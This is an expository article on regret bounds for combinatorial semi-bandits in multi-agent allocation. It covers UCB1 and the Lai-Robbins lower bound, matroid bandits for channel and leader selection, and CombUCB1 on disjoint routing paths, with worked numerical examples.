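# Combinatorial semi-bandits and their regret bounds in multi-agent allocation

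## Agents, resources and what the allocator observes

A combinatorial semi-bandit is a repeated decision problem in which a learner chooses a set of items in each round, collects the sum of their rewards and sees how much each chosen item contributed. The learner does not know any item's average reward at the start and can learn about it only by choosing that item. Many allocation problems have this form, as when a base station assigns radio channels to devices or a manager assigns tasks to workers. The items are then pairs, such as one worker and one task, and the constraints determine which pairs can be chosen together. For example, a worker who can do only one task at a time cannot appear in two pairs in the same round.

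The standard measure of performance is regret, the expected reward lost over T rounds compared with always choosing the best set. Some regret is unavoidable, because a learner that never tries an unfamiliar item may miss a good one, and trying it loses reward if the item is bad. Analyzing a particular algorithm gives an upper bound on the slowest possible growth of regret with T, and a proof that covers every reasonable algorithm gives a lower bound.

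### One player, one arm per round

In the simplest case, the learner picks one item per round. This is the multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", and its items are called arms. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the problem's origin to clinical trials, where a doctor must choose a treatment for the next patient while still learning which treatment works.

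Suppose there are K arms. Each play of arm i pays a random reward between 0 and 1, independent of earlier rewards, with an unknown mean μᵢ. Number the arms so that arm 1 is the best, and write Δᵢ = μ₁ − μᵢ for the gap of arm i, which is the average cost of playing it once. If Nᵢ(T) counts the plays of arm i in T rounds and E stands for expected value, the regret is

R(T) = Σᵢ Δᵢ · E[Nᵢ(T)].

We can bound regret by counting how often the learner plays inferior arms. Regret compares the learner with the arm that has the highest mean, which may not be the arm that gave the most reward over the T rounds. Random variation changes an arm's total reward by an amount of order √T, so a benchmark that included it would obscure the much slower growth in regret that good algorithms achieve.

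Always playing the arm with the best average so far does not work. One unlucky result can push the best arm to the bottom, and the learner then never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. The usual remedy is an upper confidence bound (UCB), an estimate plus a margin for uncertainty. The best-known version is UCB1, from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. After trying each arm once, the learner plays in round t the arm with the largest value of

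(average reward of arm i so far) + √(2 ln t / nᵢ),

where nᵢ is the number of earlier plays of arm i. The margin shrinks with every play and creeps upward while the arm sits idle, so the learner eventually returns to every arm.

The regret of UCB1 is at most 8 ln T · Σᵢ 1/Δᵢ, summed over the inferior arms, plus a term that does not grow with T. Once an inferior arm i has been played more than 8 ln T / Δᵢ² times, its margin is below Δᵢ/2. Its index then stays below μᵢ + Δᵢ = μ₁ unless its average exceeds its true mean by more than the margin. The index of the best arm is above μ₁ unless that arm's average falls below its true mean by more than its own margin. The expected number of times either exception occurs stays bounded however long the run. Arm i is therefore played at most about 8 ln T / Δᵢ² times in expectation, and each play adds Δᵢ to the regret.

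Could a cleverer rule do with fewer? Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, asked how to sample from several unknown populations so as to make the expected sum as large as possible, and they found a floor. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how fast observations from one distribution rule out another. For rewards that equal 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise (Bernoulli rewards), the divergence between success rates p and q is

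kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The Lai-Robbins lower bound, in its Bernoulli form, is

lim inf R(T)/ln T ≥ Σᵢ Δᵢ / kl(μᵢ, μ₁), as T goes to infinity,

again summed over the inferior arms. The order of the arguments matters, with the worse mean first. The bound holds for every algorithm that is consistent, meaning that on every Bernoulli instance it plays each inferior arm fewer times than any positive power of T, once T is large. Without this condition the bound would be false: a learner who plays arm 1 forever has zero regret whenever arm 1 happens to be the best.

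The proof compares the real problem, where arm i is inferior, with an alternative where arm i's mean is just above μ₁ and everything else is unchanged. Only plays of arm i provide evidence about which problem the learner faces. If the learner typically plays arm i fewer than about ln T / kl(μᵢ, μ₁) times in the real problem, the same results have a probability somewhat larger than 1/T in the alternative. But arm i is the best arm in the alternative, so the learner would be making a mistake in almost all of the T rounds. Even that small probability would make the expected number of mistakes grow like a power of T, which the consistency assumption rules out.

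For three arms with success rates 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the divergence from 0.9 is about 0.044 for the second arm and 1.03 for the third, so the coefficients of ln T are 2.25 and 0.58. The second arm adds more regret in the long run because it is nearly as good as the best arm and takes many more plays to rule out. The total is 2.83 ln T, or about 26 at T = 10,000, although the theorem is about the limit and guarantees nothing at any particular T. The UCB1 guarantee for the same arms and the same T is about 860. Most of the difference comes from UCB1's wide margin and simple proof, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe refinements that remove nearly all of this part. The rest comes from using the squared gap in place of the divergence, since kl(p, q) is at least 2(p − q)² and can be much larger. KL-UCB, which builds its margin from the divergence itself, comes arbitrarily close to the Lai-Robbins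 constant for Bernoulli rewards.

These are gap-dependent bounds, which grow like ln T with a constant that depends on the gaps. They are uninformative when a gap is tiny, because 1/Δᵢ becomes very large, but a tiny gap also does little harm. Over 10,000 rounds, an arm that is worse by 0.0001 adds at most 1 to the total regret. Regret is greatest at intermediate gaps, which are small enough to be hard to detect but large enough to matter. A minimax bound covers this worst case for a given T, and for one player it is of order √(KT). UCB rules reach that order up to a factor of √(ln T), and a modified rule called MOSS removes the factor. Quadrupling the number of rounds doubles a bound of order √T but adds only a fixed amount to one of order ln T.

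### From single arms to feasible sets

In the combinatorial version, the means are still unknown, but the learner chooses a set of arms. *Tight Regret Bounds for Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (Kveton, Ashkan and colleagues, 2015) defines the problem with d base arms and a list of feasible sets, each containing at most m arms. In every round, each base arm has a random reward between 0 and 1. Rewards are independent across rounds but may be correlated within a round, as when one storm slows several roads. The learner picks a feasible set, earns the sum of its rewards and sees each of those rewards separately. Regret compares the learner with the feasible set that has the highest expected sum, and the gap Δ is the difference in expected sum between that set and the next best one.

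Even a learner that knew all the means would have to search the feasible sets for the best one. The theory uses an oracle for this search, a routine that returns the best feasible set for any given values of the base arms. Gai, Krishnamachari and Jain (2010) note in *Combinatorial Network Optimization with Unknown Variables* that the search is NP-hard in general, so no fast method is known, but that matchings, shortest paths and spanning trees have efficient algorithms. To apply the UCB idea, the learner computes an upper confidence bound for each base arm and passes these bounds to the oracle as if they were the true values. Kveton and colleagues call this method CombUCB1.

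The allocation problem here has M agents and K resources, with M ≤ K. A base arm is one agent-resource pair, so there are d = MK base arms. A feasible set is a matching, in which each agent gets one resource and no resource goes to two agents, so each set contains m = M base arms. Boursier and Perchet (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-player Bandits*, define the value of a matching as the sum of the mean rewards of its pairs, and they treat the problem of a central planner who chooses for all agents as a combinatorial bandit of this kind.

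### Three agents and three tasks

Agents A, B and C are to do tasks 1, 2 and 3. Their mean rewards, which the planner does not know, are:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

There are nine base arms and six matchings. Write A2 for agent A on task 2.

| Matching | Expected total | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|
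| A2, B1, C3 | 2.1 | 0 |
| A1, B2, C3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| A1, B3, C2 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| A3, B1, C2 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| A2, B3, C1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| A3, B2, C1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The best matching is worth 2.1 per round and the next best 1.8, so the gap Δ is 0.3. A planner who chooses A1, B2, C3 in each of 100 rounds has a total regret of 30.

The best matching leaves out the best pair in the table. A is the strongest agent on task 1, but A loses only 0.1 by moving to task 2, while B would lose 0.4, and the difference is the gap of 0.3. A planner who repeatedly picked the largest available entry would choose A1, C2 and B3, for a total of 1.7. The planner therefore has to know how much each agent loses by moving, as well as who is best at each task.

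The example also shows how a planner without a confidence margin can keep choosing a suboptimal matching. Suppose B fails on the first try at task 1, and the planner records a value of 0 for that pair but has correct values for all the others. Its estimate for A2, B1, C3 is then 1.3, so it picks A1, B2, C3 instead. That matching never tests B on task 1 again, so the error persists and adds 0.3 to the regret in every round.

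### What one round reveals

The "semi" in semi-bandit refers to the feedback, which lies between full information and full-bandit feedback. Audibert, Bubeck and Lugosi (2013), in *Regret in Online Combinatorial Optimization*, illustrate all three with packets sent through a network. After each packet, the sender might learn the delay on every link (full information), the delay on each link of the chosen path (semi-bandit feedback), or only the packet's total delay (full-bandit feedback). If each choice contains a single item, semi-bandit and full-bandit feedback both reduce to ordinary bandit feedback.

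In the three-agent example, every reward is either a success (1) or a failure (0). Suppose in some round A would succeed on tasks 1 and 2, B on task 1 only, and C on tasks 2 and 3. The planner has assigned A to task 1, B to task 2, and C to task 3, so it earns a total reward of 2.

| Feedback | What the planner sees |
|---|---|
| Full information | All nine results, including that A2, B1, C3 would have earned 3 |
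| Semi-bandit | A succeeded on task 1, B failed on task 2, C succeeded on task 3 |
| Full-bandit | The total was 2 |

Under full information, the planner learns the same thing whichever matching it chooses, so it has no need to explore. It can simply choose the matching with the best averages so far. The chance that this is the wrong matching falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so the total expected loss stays bounded however long the run. Wen, Han and Zhou (2025), in *Optimal Arm Elimination Algorithms for Combinatorial Bandits*, note that a simple greedy algorithm achieves this constant regret when rewards follow fixed distributions. Under semi-bandit feedback, regret generally grows logarithmically with the number of rounds, because the planner doesn't observe pairs outside the chosen matching.

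Under full-bandit feedback, the planner also cannot tell from a total of 2 which of the three agents failed, and averaging over many rounds does not fully solve this. Suppose all of A's rewards rose by 0.05 and all of C's fell by 0.05. Every matching contains exactly one pair with A and one with C, so the changes would cancel in every total and the planner could not detect them.

The same trick works with tasks. Adding a separate constant to each row and column of the table leaves every matching's total unchanged, as long as the six constants sum to zero. That condition removes one of the six degrees of freedom. Another is redundant, because raising every row by some amount and lowering every column by the same amount leaves the table as it was. The nine means can therefore change in four independent ways without affecting any total, so the allocator can learn only 9 − 4 = 5 independent quantities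 from totals.

Each matching can be written as a 3-by-3 permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in every row and column and 0 elsewhere. The six such matrices span a space of only five dimensions. For n agents and n tasks the dimension is (n − 1)² + 1, which *Extremal Families for Matchings in Permutations* (Cao and Zhang, 2026) derives by counting the row and column shifts. The table of matchings confirms this for n = 3. The matchings A1, B2, C3; A2, B3, C1; and A3, B1, C2 together use each of the nine pairs once, and so do the other three matchings. The expected totals in each group must therefore have the same sum, which is 5.0, so any five of the expected totals determine the sixth.

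A planner can still find the best matching from totals, since the ranking of matchings depends on totals alone. But without further knowledge about the shape of the reward distributions, the planner cannot learn from totals how good each agent is at each task. Totals are also noisier, because each one combines the random variation of all m pairs. Observing only totals increases regret. When rewards can change arbitrarily, Audibert and colleagues give minimax rates of order m√(T log(d/m)) for full information and √(mdT) for semi-bandit feedback, against at least m√(dT) for totals only.

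### Few pairs, many matchings

The three-agent example is misleading because it has more base arms than matchings. Four agents and four tasks give 16 base arms (agent-task pairs) but 24 matchings, and the gap grows quickly with more agents and tasks. In general, M agents and K resources give MK pairs. The first agent can take any of the K resources, the second any of the remaining K − 1, and so on, which gives K!/(K − M)! matchings.

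| Agents and tasks | Pairs (base arms) | Matchings | Dimensions spanned by totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 25 | 120 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 3,628,800 | 82 |
| 20 | 400 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 362 |

A planner could ignore the pairs, treat each matching as a single arm and run UCB1 on the total rewards. Gai and colleagues use this as their example of what not to do. Its memory use and regret bound both grow in proportion to the number of matchings. UCB1 also begins by trying every arm once. At one round per second, this takes 42 days with ten agents and longer than the age of the universe with twenty.

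Their alternative stores two numbers for each pair, its average reward and how often the planner has observed it, so memory grows with MK. They proved a regret bound that is polynomial in the number of base arms and logarithmic in T. The gain comes from the fact that one observation of a pair improves the estimate of every matching that contains it. With ten agents and ten tasks, each pair belongs to 9! = 362,880 matchings. If the agents rotate through the tasks, ten rounds are enough to observe all 100 pairs once, which gives a rough value for each of the 3.6 million matchings.

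Some of this gain remains even when the planner sees only total rewards. Because each total is a sum of individual rewards, a planner with ten agents has 82 unknown quantities to estimate instead of 3.6 million. The planner also doesn't need to design the set of matchings carefully. *Random Permutation Matrices Form a Basis with High Probability* (Jiang, 2026) proves that (n − 1)² + 1 matchings drawn at random almost always span the whole space when n is large, and that the main way they fail is that some pair never appears in the sample. But with ten agents, the planner needs at least 82 rounds before the totals can determine the value of every matching, compared with ten rounds under semi-bandit feedback, and each total carries the noise of ten rewards.

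## Choosing which channels to use when all users value them alike

Suppose one controller assigns M users to K radio channels in every round, and each channel's chance of carrying a message is the same for every user. The total reward then depends only on which M channels are in use. The controller needs to estimate only one value per channel, because any user's trial of a channel is evidence about its value for all users. So there are d = K base arms instead of MK, and every set of m = M channels is feasible. Boursier and Perchet identify this as the problem of bandits with multiple plays, in which a single player pulls M of K arms per round and sees the reward from each.

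### The cost of ruling out a channel

Anantharam, Varaiya and Walrand (1987), in *Asymptotically efficient allocation rules for the multiarmed bandit problem with multiple plays*, extended the Lai-Robbins lower bound to this problem and constructed a rule that attains it. Number the channels from best to worst, and let channel i succeed with probability μᵢ, independently of the others and with no two means equal. For such Bernoulli rewards, Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa (2015), in *Optimal Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem*, write the bound as

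lim inf R(T)/ln T ≥ Σ_{i>M} (μ_M − μᵢ) / kl(μᵢ, μ_M), as T goes to infinity.

Like the Lai-Robbins bound, this lower bound holds for every consistent algorithm. It also holds for users who have no controller, since a controller could imitate whatever they do.

Each term is a number of trials multiplied by the regret per trial. The controller must try channel i about ln T / kl(μᵢ, μ_M) times to rule it out. The comparison is with the M-th best channel because channel i only has to beat that one to join the best set. The proof raises μᵢ to just above μ_M and leaves everything else unchanged, as the single-arm proof raised it to just above μ₁. Each trial adds at least μ_M − μᵢ to the regret, because channel i takes the place of a channel at least as good as the M-th best.

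The best M channels contribute nothing to the sum because the controller learns about them while using them, which adds no regret. *Combinatorial Bandits Revisited* (Combes, Talebi and colleagues, 2015) explains that such lower bounds usually scale with d − m because that is the number of means the learner does not observe while it plays the best set.

Lai and Robbins, like Komiyama and colleagues, put the worse mean first in the divergence, but Boursier and Perchet write kl(μ_M, μᵢ), with the better mean first. The worse mean belongs first because the evidence is the results from channel i, which follow its true mean μᵢ.

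Suppose there are two users and four channels with means 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The best set is the first two channels, so the controller has to learn that the other two have lower means than the second channel's 0.8.

| Channel | Cost per trial | kl(μᵢ, 0.8) | Coefficient of ln T | Trials when ln T = ln 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.105 | 1.91 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.223 | 1.34 | 41 |

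The coefficients add up to 3.26, and multiplying by ln 10,000 gives about 30. The rate is asymptotic, so it doesn't guarantee this figure at T = 10,000. Reversing the arguments would give a coefficient of 3.74, which cannot be a lower bound because some algorithms achieve 3.26. For means of 0.2 and 0.1, however, the reversed formula gives a valid but weaker bound, with a coefficient of 2.25 instead of 2.73.

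Adding users can make the problem easier or harder. On the same four channels, the coefficient is 4.00 for one user, 3.26 for two and 4.90 for three. With three users, only the worst channel is outside the best set, but the controller needs many trials to tell 0.5 from 0.6. With four users, every channel is used, so the regret is zero.

### Two bad channels in the same round

With one user, regret depends only on how many times each inferior channel is tried. With several users, it also depends on which channels are tried together. In the example, trying the 0.6 channel and the 0.5 channel in separate rounds, each alongside the 0.9 channel, adds 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 to the regret. Trying both in one round and using the best pair in the other adds 0.6, because the 0.9 channel goes unused in one round. An algorithm can therefore make the minimum number of trials and still exceed the minimum regret.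 Komiyama and colleagues point out that an optimal algorithm must use at most one inferior channel in almost every round.

The rule from 1987 achieves the bound but needs statistics that are hard to compute. Komiyama and colleagues proved that a much simpler method, MP-TS, also achieves it for Bernoulli rewards, up to a term of order (ln T)^(2/3). MP-TS is a version of Thompson sampling in which the controller keeps a probability distribution over each channel's success rate, based on that channel's past successes and failures. In each round, the controller draws one value from each distribution and uses the M channels with the highest draws.

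The separate draws make it unlikely that two bad channels are chosen in the same round. Roughly speaking, a good algorithm uses a given bad channel in round t with probability of order 1/t, which adds up to about ln T uses over T rounds. If the draws are independent, two bad channels appear together with probability of order 1/t², and the sum of those probabilities stays bounded as T grows. Upper confidence bounds contain no such randomness, so the indices of two bad channels could rise together. Komiyama and colleagues could bound the number of trials for a KL-UCB version but could not prove that its regret was optimal. Their simulations suggested that it was.

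### From channels to matroids

A controller who knew the means could take the best channel, then the next best, until M channels were in use. The same greedy procedure failed in the three-agent example, where it began by assigning agent A to task 1. The theory of matroids describes exactly when greedy choice works.

A matroid is a set of base arms with a rule for which subsets are "independent", meaning allowed. The empty set is independent, and so is every subset of an independent set. The rule must also satisfy the augmentation property: if one independent set is smaller than another, some element found only in the larger set can be added to the smaller one, leaving it independent. All maximal independent sets, called bases, therefore have the same size m. The learner chooses one basis per round.

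The channel problem is the simplest case, the uniform matroid, in which every set of at most M channels is independent. If one independent set is smaller than another, any channel found only in the larger set can be added to the smaller one. Matchings lack this property. The matching {A2, B1} has one more pair than {A1}, but neither of its pairs can be added to {A1}, because A2 would use agent A twice and B1 would use task 1 twice. A greedy planner that starts with A1 can therefore no longer choose either pair in the best matching.

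Many other constraints do form matroids. If the channels belong to frequency bands and the controller may use only one per band, the constraint is a partition matroid. The links of a network form a graphic matroid if a set is independent when it contains no loop, and the bases are the spanning trees if the network is connected. A transversal matroid arises when the controller selects agents who can all be matched to different tasks and an agent's value does not depend on the task.

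### Charging each mistake to one exchange

*Matroid Bandits* (Kveton, Wen and colleagues, 2014) introduced the learning version of this problem and an algorithm called Optimistic Matroid Maximization (OMM). OMM computes a UCB1 index for each base arm, then adds arms from highest index to lowest, skipping any that would violate independence. For channels, OMM uses the M with the highest indices. Most of the computation in each round is sorting d numbers and checking independence.

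The regret analysis pairs the base arms that OMM picks in a round, a₁, …, a_m in order, with the members of the best set. Kveton and colleagues prove that each aₖ can be given a different partner that OMM could have picked instead of aₖ at that step. A base arm in both sets is its own partner. To construct the pairing, they work backwards from the last pick, using the augmentation property to find each partner.

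Because OMM is greedy, it picked aₖ over its partner only if aₖ had at least as high an index. The round's regret is the sum of the differences in mean between partners, so the argument for UCB1 applies to each pair of base arms. Unless an estimated mean is off by more than its confidence margin, OMM can pick a base arm that is worse than its partner by Δ only while it has observed that arm at most 8 ln T / Δ² times.

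Suppose a controller in the channel example uses the 0.6 and 0.5 channels together. The loss of 0.6 is the sum of 0.9 − 0.6 and 0.8 − 0.5, and in each comparison the worse channel had the higher index. Without the matroid property, we know only that the chosen set had the highest total index. Small overestimates across all m base arms could then combine to cause the mistake, and the general semi-bandit bound has an extra factor of m.

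A bad base arm may replace different members of the best set in different rounds, so adding a separate bound for each possible partner could bring the factor m back. But every use of a bad base arm improves its estimate for all later comparisons. In the worst case it first replaces the best partner, where the loss per round is largest, but it can win that comparison only for a short time. It then moves on to closer partners, and the earlier trials still count. Adding up the stages gives a total of at most 16 ln T / Δₑ for base arm e, where Δₑ is the smallest difference between e and any better member of the best set. The regret of OMM is therefore at most

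Σₑ (16/Δₑ) ln T + a constant,

summed over the d − m base arms outside the best set. This is of order d ln T / Δ, where Δ is the smallest Δₑ.

For the four channels, the bound is 133 ln T plus a constant, or about 1,240 in total at T = 10,000. This is about forty times the asymptotic rate of 30, but well below the 6,000 a controller would lose by always using the worst pair. Kveton and colleagues also prove a bound that does not depend on the gaps, 8√(mdT ln T) plus a constant, which is within a factor of order √(ln T) of the minimax rate. In this example it is almost 7,000, which exceeds the loss from always using the worst pair, so it is uninformative at T = 10,000.

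The lower bound shows that the dependence on d − m and Δ is necessary, but its proof covers only a special family of partition matroids. In this family, each group has one base arm with mean 0.5, and all its other arms have mean 0.5 − Δ. The learner then faces m separate bandit problems, and summing their Lai-Robbins bounds gives a total regret of at least (d − m)/(4Δ) · ln T as T grows large.

Kveton and colleagues tested OMM on data from Kiva, a microfinance site. From 232 lending partners, the learner chose a set that could each be matched to a different one of 51 lender groups, and the reward measured whether the partners' loans were repaid. Over 15,000 rounds, OMM's return approached that of the best selection, which had 46 partners. They also tested OMM on learning low-delay spanning trees in six internet providers' networks. In the network with the most links (972), the trees it chose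 over 1,000 rounds averaged 641 milliseconds of delay, compared with 630 for the best tree and 677 for a policy that explored at random 10% of the time. The simulated delays had unbounded noise, which the theorem does not cover.

### Selecting leaders in a multi-agent system

In a leader-follower system, an operator controls a few agents directly and the rest respond to them. Clark, Bushnell and Poovendran, in *On leader selection for performance and controllability in multi-agent systems*, study how to choose leaders so that the operator can steer the followers and get good performance, such as robustness to noise. Talebi and Proutiere (2016), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Stochastic Matroid Bandit Optimization*, consider an operator who does not know in advance how good each candidate is. In each round the operator selects a set of leaders that forms a basis of a matroid and sees whether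 each one succeeds or fails. If the only constraint is the number of leaders, this is the same as the channel problem.

Talebi and Proutiere proved a lower bound for every matroid and every set of distinct Bernoulli means, provided that rewards are independent across base arms. For a base arm i outside the best set, let σ(i) be the weakest member of that set that i could replace without breaking the rule. The bound is

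lim inf R(T)/ln T ≥ Σᵢ (μ_σ(i) − μᵢ) / kl(μᵢ, μ_σ(i)).

When all sets of M are allowed, σ(i) is always the M-th best and the formula reduces to the 1987 bound. Constraints on the allowed sets can lower the bound. Suppose the 0.9 and 0.6 channels share one band, the 0.8 and 0.5 channels share another, and the controller must use one from each. The best pair is the same as before, but the 0.6 channel can now replace only the 0.9 channel, and those two are easier to tell apart than the 0.6 and 0.8 channels. The coefficient therefore falls from 3.26 to 2.31.

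Their algorithm, KL-OSM, replaces the UCB1 index in OMM with the KL-UCB index, and they state an upper bound with the same leading constant as the lower bound. The published proof has a gap. It bounds how often the learner selects each bad base arm i, then counts the loss from every selection as μ_σ(i) − μᵢ, the smallest possible, without showing that i rarely replaces an arm better than σ(i). The same difficulty stopped Komiyama and colleagues. The gap does not affect the lower bound, and MP-TS attains that bound for the channel problem anyway.

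In simulations, KL-OSM had much lower regret than OMM. One test used the 125 spanning trees on five nodes, with success rates of 0.8 for the four links of the best tree and 0.6 for the other six. The lower-bound formula for this test gives 11.5 ln T after T rounds, or about 132 after 100,000 rounds, but KL-OSM's average regret was below that curve. Talebi and Proutiere note that this doesn't contradict the theorem, which holds only as T goes to infinity.

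Talebi and Proutiere did not simulate a leader-follower system. Their model assumes that leaders' contributions add up, but if two leaders influence mostly the same followers, the second may add little. Talebi and Proutiere leave rewards with such diminishing returns to future work.

### Recent algorithms

Running the greedy procedure every round is fast for channels but can be slow when checking independence takes a lot of computation. Delage and Gaudel (2025), in *Efficient Matroid Bandit Linear Optimization Leveraging Unimodality*, use the fact that any suboptimal basis can be improved by exchanging a single base arm. Their algorithm keeps a current best guess and compares it only with bases one exchange away. It checks independence in only about ln ln T rounds, and its regret is at most of order Σᵢ 8 ln T / (μ_σ(i) − μᵢ).

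All these guarantees assume that each base arm's mean stays fixed. Chen and Honda (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Matroid Semi-Bandit Problems*, drop that assumption. Their algorithm adds random noise to each base arm's estimated total loss and runs the greedy procedure on the result. Its regret is of order √(mdT), the minimax rate, even if rewards change arbitrarily. If the means are fixed, the regret grows only logarithmically with T, plus a constant term of order m³d/Δ. Earlier methods with both guarantees had to solve an optimization problem in every round and had no known polynomial-time implementation for matroids in general.

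## Routing over disjoint paths, where the general bound is tight

Suppose an operator routes one packet across a network each round. The base arms are the links, each feasible set is a path of at most m links, and a link's reward measures how well it carried the packet. The operator sees the reward of every link on the chosen path.

Paths do not form a matroid, because replacing one link with another usually breaks the path. The exchange argument that kept m out of the regret bound for channels therefore fails. In *Tight Regret Bounds for Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits*, Kveton and colleagues proved that regret of order md ln T/Δ is unavoidable for some networks and that CombUCB1 never exceeds this order. The networks in their lower bound consist of d/m paths that share no links.

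With five such routes of four links each, d = 20 and m = 4. Every link on the best route has a mean reward of 0.5, and every other link has a mean of 0.4. The best route earns 2.0 per round on average and each of the others earns 1.6, so the gap is Δ = 0.4.

### How CombUCB1 chooses a path

CombUCB1 first observes every link at least once. In each round of this stage, it assigns a value of 1 to unobserved links and 0 to observed ones, calls the oracle to find the best path, and sends a packet along it. Each round covers at least one new link, so the stage takes at most d rounds. With five disjoint routes, it takes five rounds.

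Every later round has three steps:

1. For each link, compute its average reward plus the margin √(1.5 ln t / s), where t is the number of rounds so far and s is the number of times the operator has observed that link.
2. Pass these upper confidence bounds to the oracle, which returns the path with the highest total.
3. Send the packet along that path, observe the reward of each link on it, and update the averages and counts of those links only.

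The algorithm is fast whenever the oracle is fast. If finding the best set takes too long, Kveton and colleagues suggest using an approximate oracle and measuring regret against the best set it can find.

The margins of a path's links add up. After 10,000 rounds, a link with 100 observations has a margin of 0.37, so a path of four such links has a total margin of 1.49. This is well above the gap of 0.4, so the operator may still choose the path even if its averages are accurate.

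### Sharing the regret among the links

Suppose that every margin is at least as large as the error in its link's average. The rounds in which this fails, together with the initial stage, add at most (π²/3 + 1)md to the expected regret, however large T is. In all other rounds, the best path's index is at least its true value. CombUCB1 can then choose a path with gap Δ only if that path's index exceeds its own true value by at least Δ. Since each link's index is at most two margins above its mean, this requires

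Δ ≤ 2 Σₑ √(1.5 ln T / nₑ),

where the sum is over the links e that are on the chosen path but not on the best one, and nₑ is the number of observations of link e.

If all these links had more than 6m² ln T / Δ² observations, each margin would be below Δ/(2m) and the inequality would fail, so at least one link has at most that many. The simplest way to finish the proof is to attribute the whole loss Δ to that link. Its count rises by one each time, so this can happen about 6m² ln T / Δ² times per link, and the d links together account for a regret of about 6m²d ln T / Δ. The best earlier bound for CombUCB1, from *Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chen, Wang and Yuan, 2013), was of this order.

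This count is too pessimistic. A single link can cause the mistake on its own only if its margin is about Δ/2, so it has at most about 6 ln T / Δ² observations. The factor m² appears only if all m links contribute small errors, and the round then adds an observation to each of them.

In general, suppose k links contribute equally to the mistake. Each has at most about 6k² ln T / Δ² observations, and every such round adds one observation to each of the k links. With d links, there are at most about 6kd ln T / Δ² such rounds. This is largest when k = m, and multiplying by the loss per round, Δ, gives 6md ln T / Δ.

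This calculation is only a sketch, because a real path can mix links with very different counts. Kveton and colleagues handle the mixtures in two ways, starting with the case where every bad path has the same gap. Their simpler proof distinguishes two situations:

- At least m^(2/3) of the links have at most 24m² ln T / Δ² observations.
- Fewer than m^(2/3) links do, but one link has at most 24m^(4/3) ln T / Δ² observations.

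Each situation can occur at most 24m^(4/3)d ln T / Δ² times, so the regret is at most 48m^(4/3)d ln T / Δ plus a constant. The full proof reduces m^(4/3) to m by using an infinite series of thresholds. At the first level, at least 0.24m links have at most about 24m² ln T / Δ² observations each. At the second, at least 0.056m links have at most about 3.5m² ln T / Δ² each. The minimum number of links and the limit on observations both keep falling geometrically at later levels. Every mistake belongs to some level, and the total regret is at most 267md ln T / Δ plus a constant.

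When bad paths have different gaps, let Δₑ be the smallest gap of any bad path that contains link e. The bound becomes

Σₑ (534m/Δₑ) ln T + a constant,

summed over the links outside the best path. The constant doubles because a link may first appear in very bad paths and later in better ones, as with a bad channel that replaces different members of the best set.

The minimax bound follows from dividing the paths into two groups by whether their gap is below some ε. Paths with smaller gaps add at most εT to the regret, and the others add at most 534md ln T / ε. Choosing ε to balance these two terms gives a regret of at most 47√(mdT ln T) plus a constant.

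### Links that share one random reward

For the lower bound, all m links on a route share a single reward in each round, either 0 or 1. Rewards are independent across routes. Each link on the best route has a mean reward of 0.5, and every other link has a mean of 0.5 − Δ/m.

Seeing all m rewards is then no more informative than seeing one. The operator faces an ordinary bandit problem with d/m arms, except that each reward is multiplied by m. By the Lai-Robbins bound, a consistent algorithm must try each bad route about ln T / kl(0.5 − Δ/m, 0.5) times, at a cost of Δ per trial. The divergence is at most 4Δ²/m², so over the d/m − 1 bad routes

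lim inf R(T)/ln T ≥ (d/m − 1) · Δ · m²/(4Δ²) = (d − m)m/(4Δ), as T goes to infinity.

The problem is hard because a total gap of Δ leaves a difference of only Δ/m on each link, and observing m copies of the same random result gives no more information than observing one. The bound holds even if the learner knows in advance that the links share their rewards.

The same construction gives a minimax lower bound. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that any algorithm for K arms has a worst-case regret of at least min(√(KT), T)/20. Substituting K = d/m and multiplying by m gives

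R(T) ≥ min(√(mdT), mT)/20

for some set of disjoint routes. This holds at every T and needs no consistency assumption. The upper bound exceeds it by a factor of √(ln T), apart from constants.

The constant is 534 in the general upper bound and 1/4 in the lower bound. The table gives the coefficients of ln T for the example.

| Bound | Coefficient of ln T | Five routes of four links |
|---|---|---|
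| Lower bound as stated | (d − m)m/(4Δ) | 40 |
| Lower bound with the exact divergence | (d/m − 1)Δ / kl(0.4, 0.5) | 79 |
| Upper bound for shared rewards | 6m(d − m)/Δ | 960 |
| Simpler proof, equal gaps | 48m^(4/3)d/Δ | 15,200 |
| Full proof, equal gaps | 267md/Δ | 53,400 |
| Full proof, any gaps | 534m(d − m)/Δ | 85,400 |

Part of the difference comes from the lower bound. For small gaps, the divergence is close to 2Δ²/m², half the value used in the simplified formula, so the constant 1/4 could be almost 1/2.

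Most of the gap arises because the upper bound has to cover more general networks, where paths overlap and links may be observed very different numbers of times. On disjoint routes with shared rewards, all links on a route have the same average and have been observed the same number of times. CombUCB1 therefore behaves like UCB1 on whole routes and stops choosing a bad one after about 6m² ln T / Δ² trials, which gives the coefficient of 960. The simpler proof also gives a smaller bound than the full one for every m up to 172, although its bound grows faster with m.

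None of these upper bounds is useful for short runs. Always choosing a bad route loses 0.4 per round, or 4,000 over 10,000 rounds, while the 960 ln T bound is about 8,800. That bound falls below the loss from always choosing a bad route only after about 25,000 rounds, and the bound from the simpler proof does so only after about 500,000.

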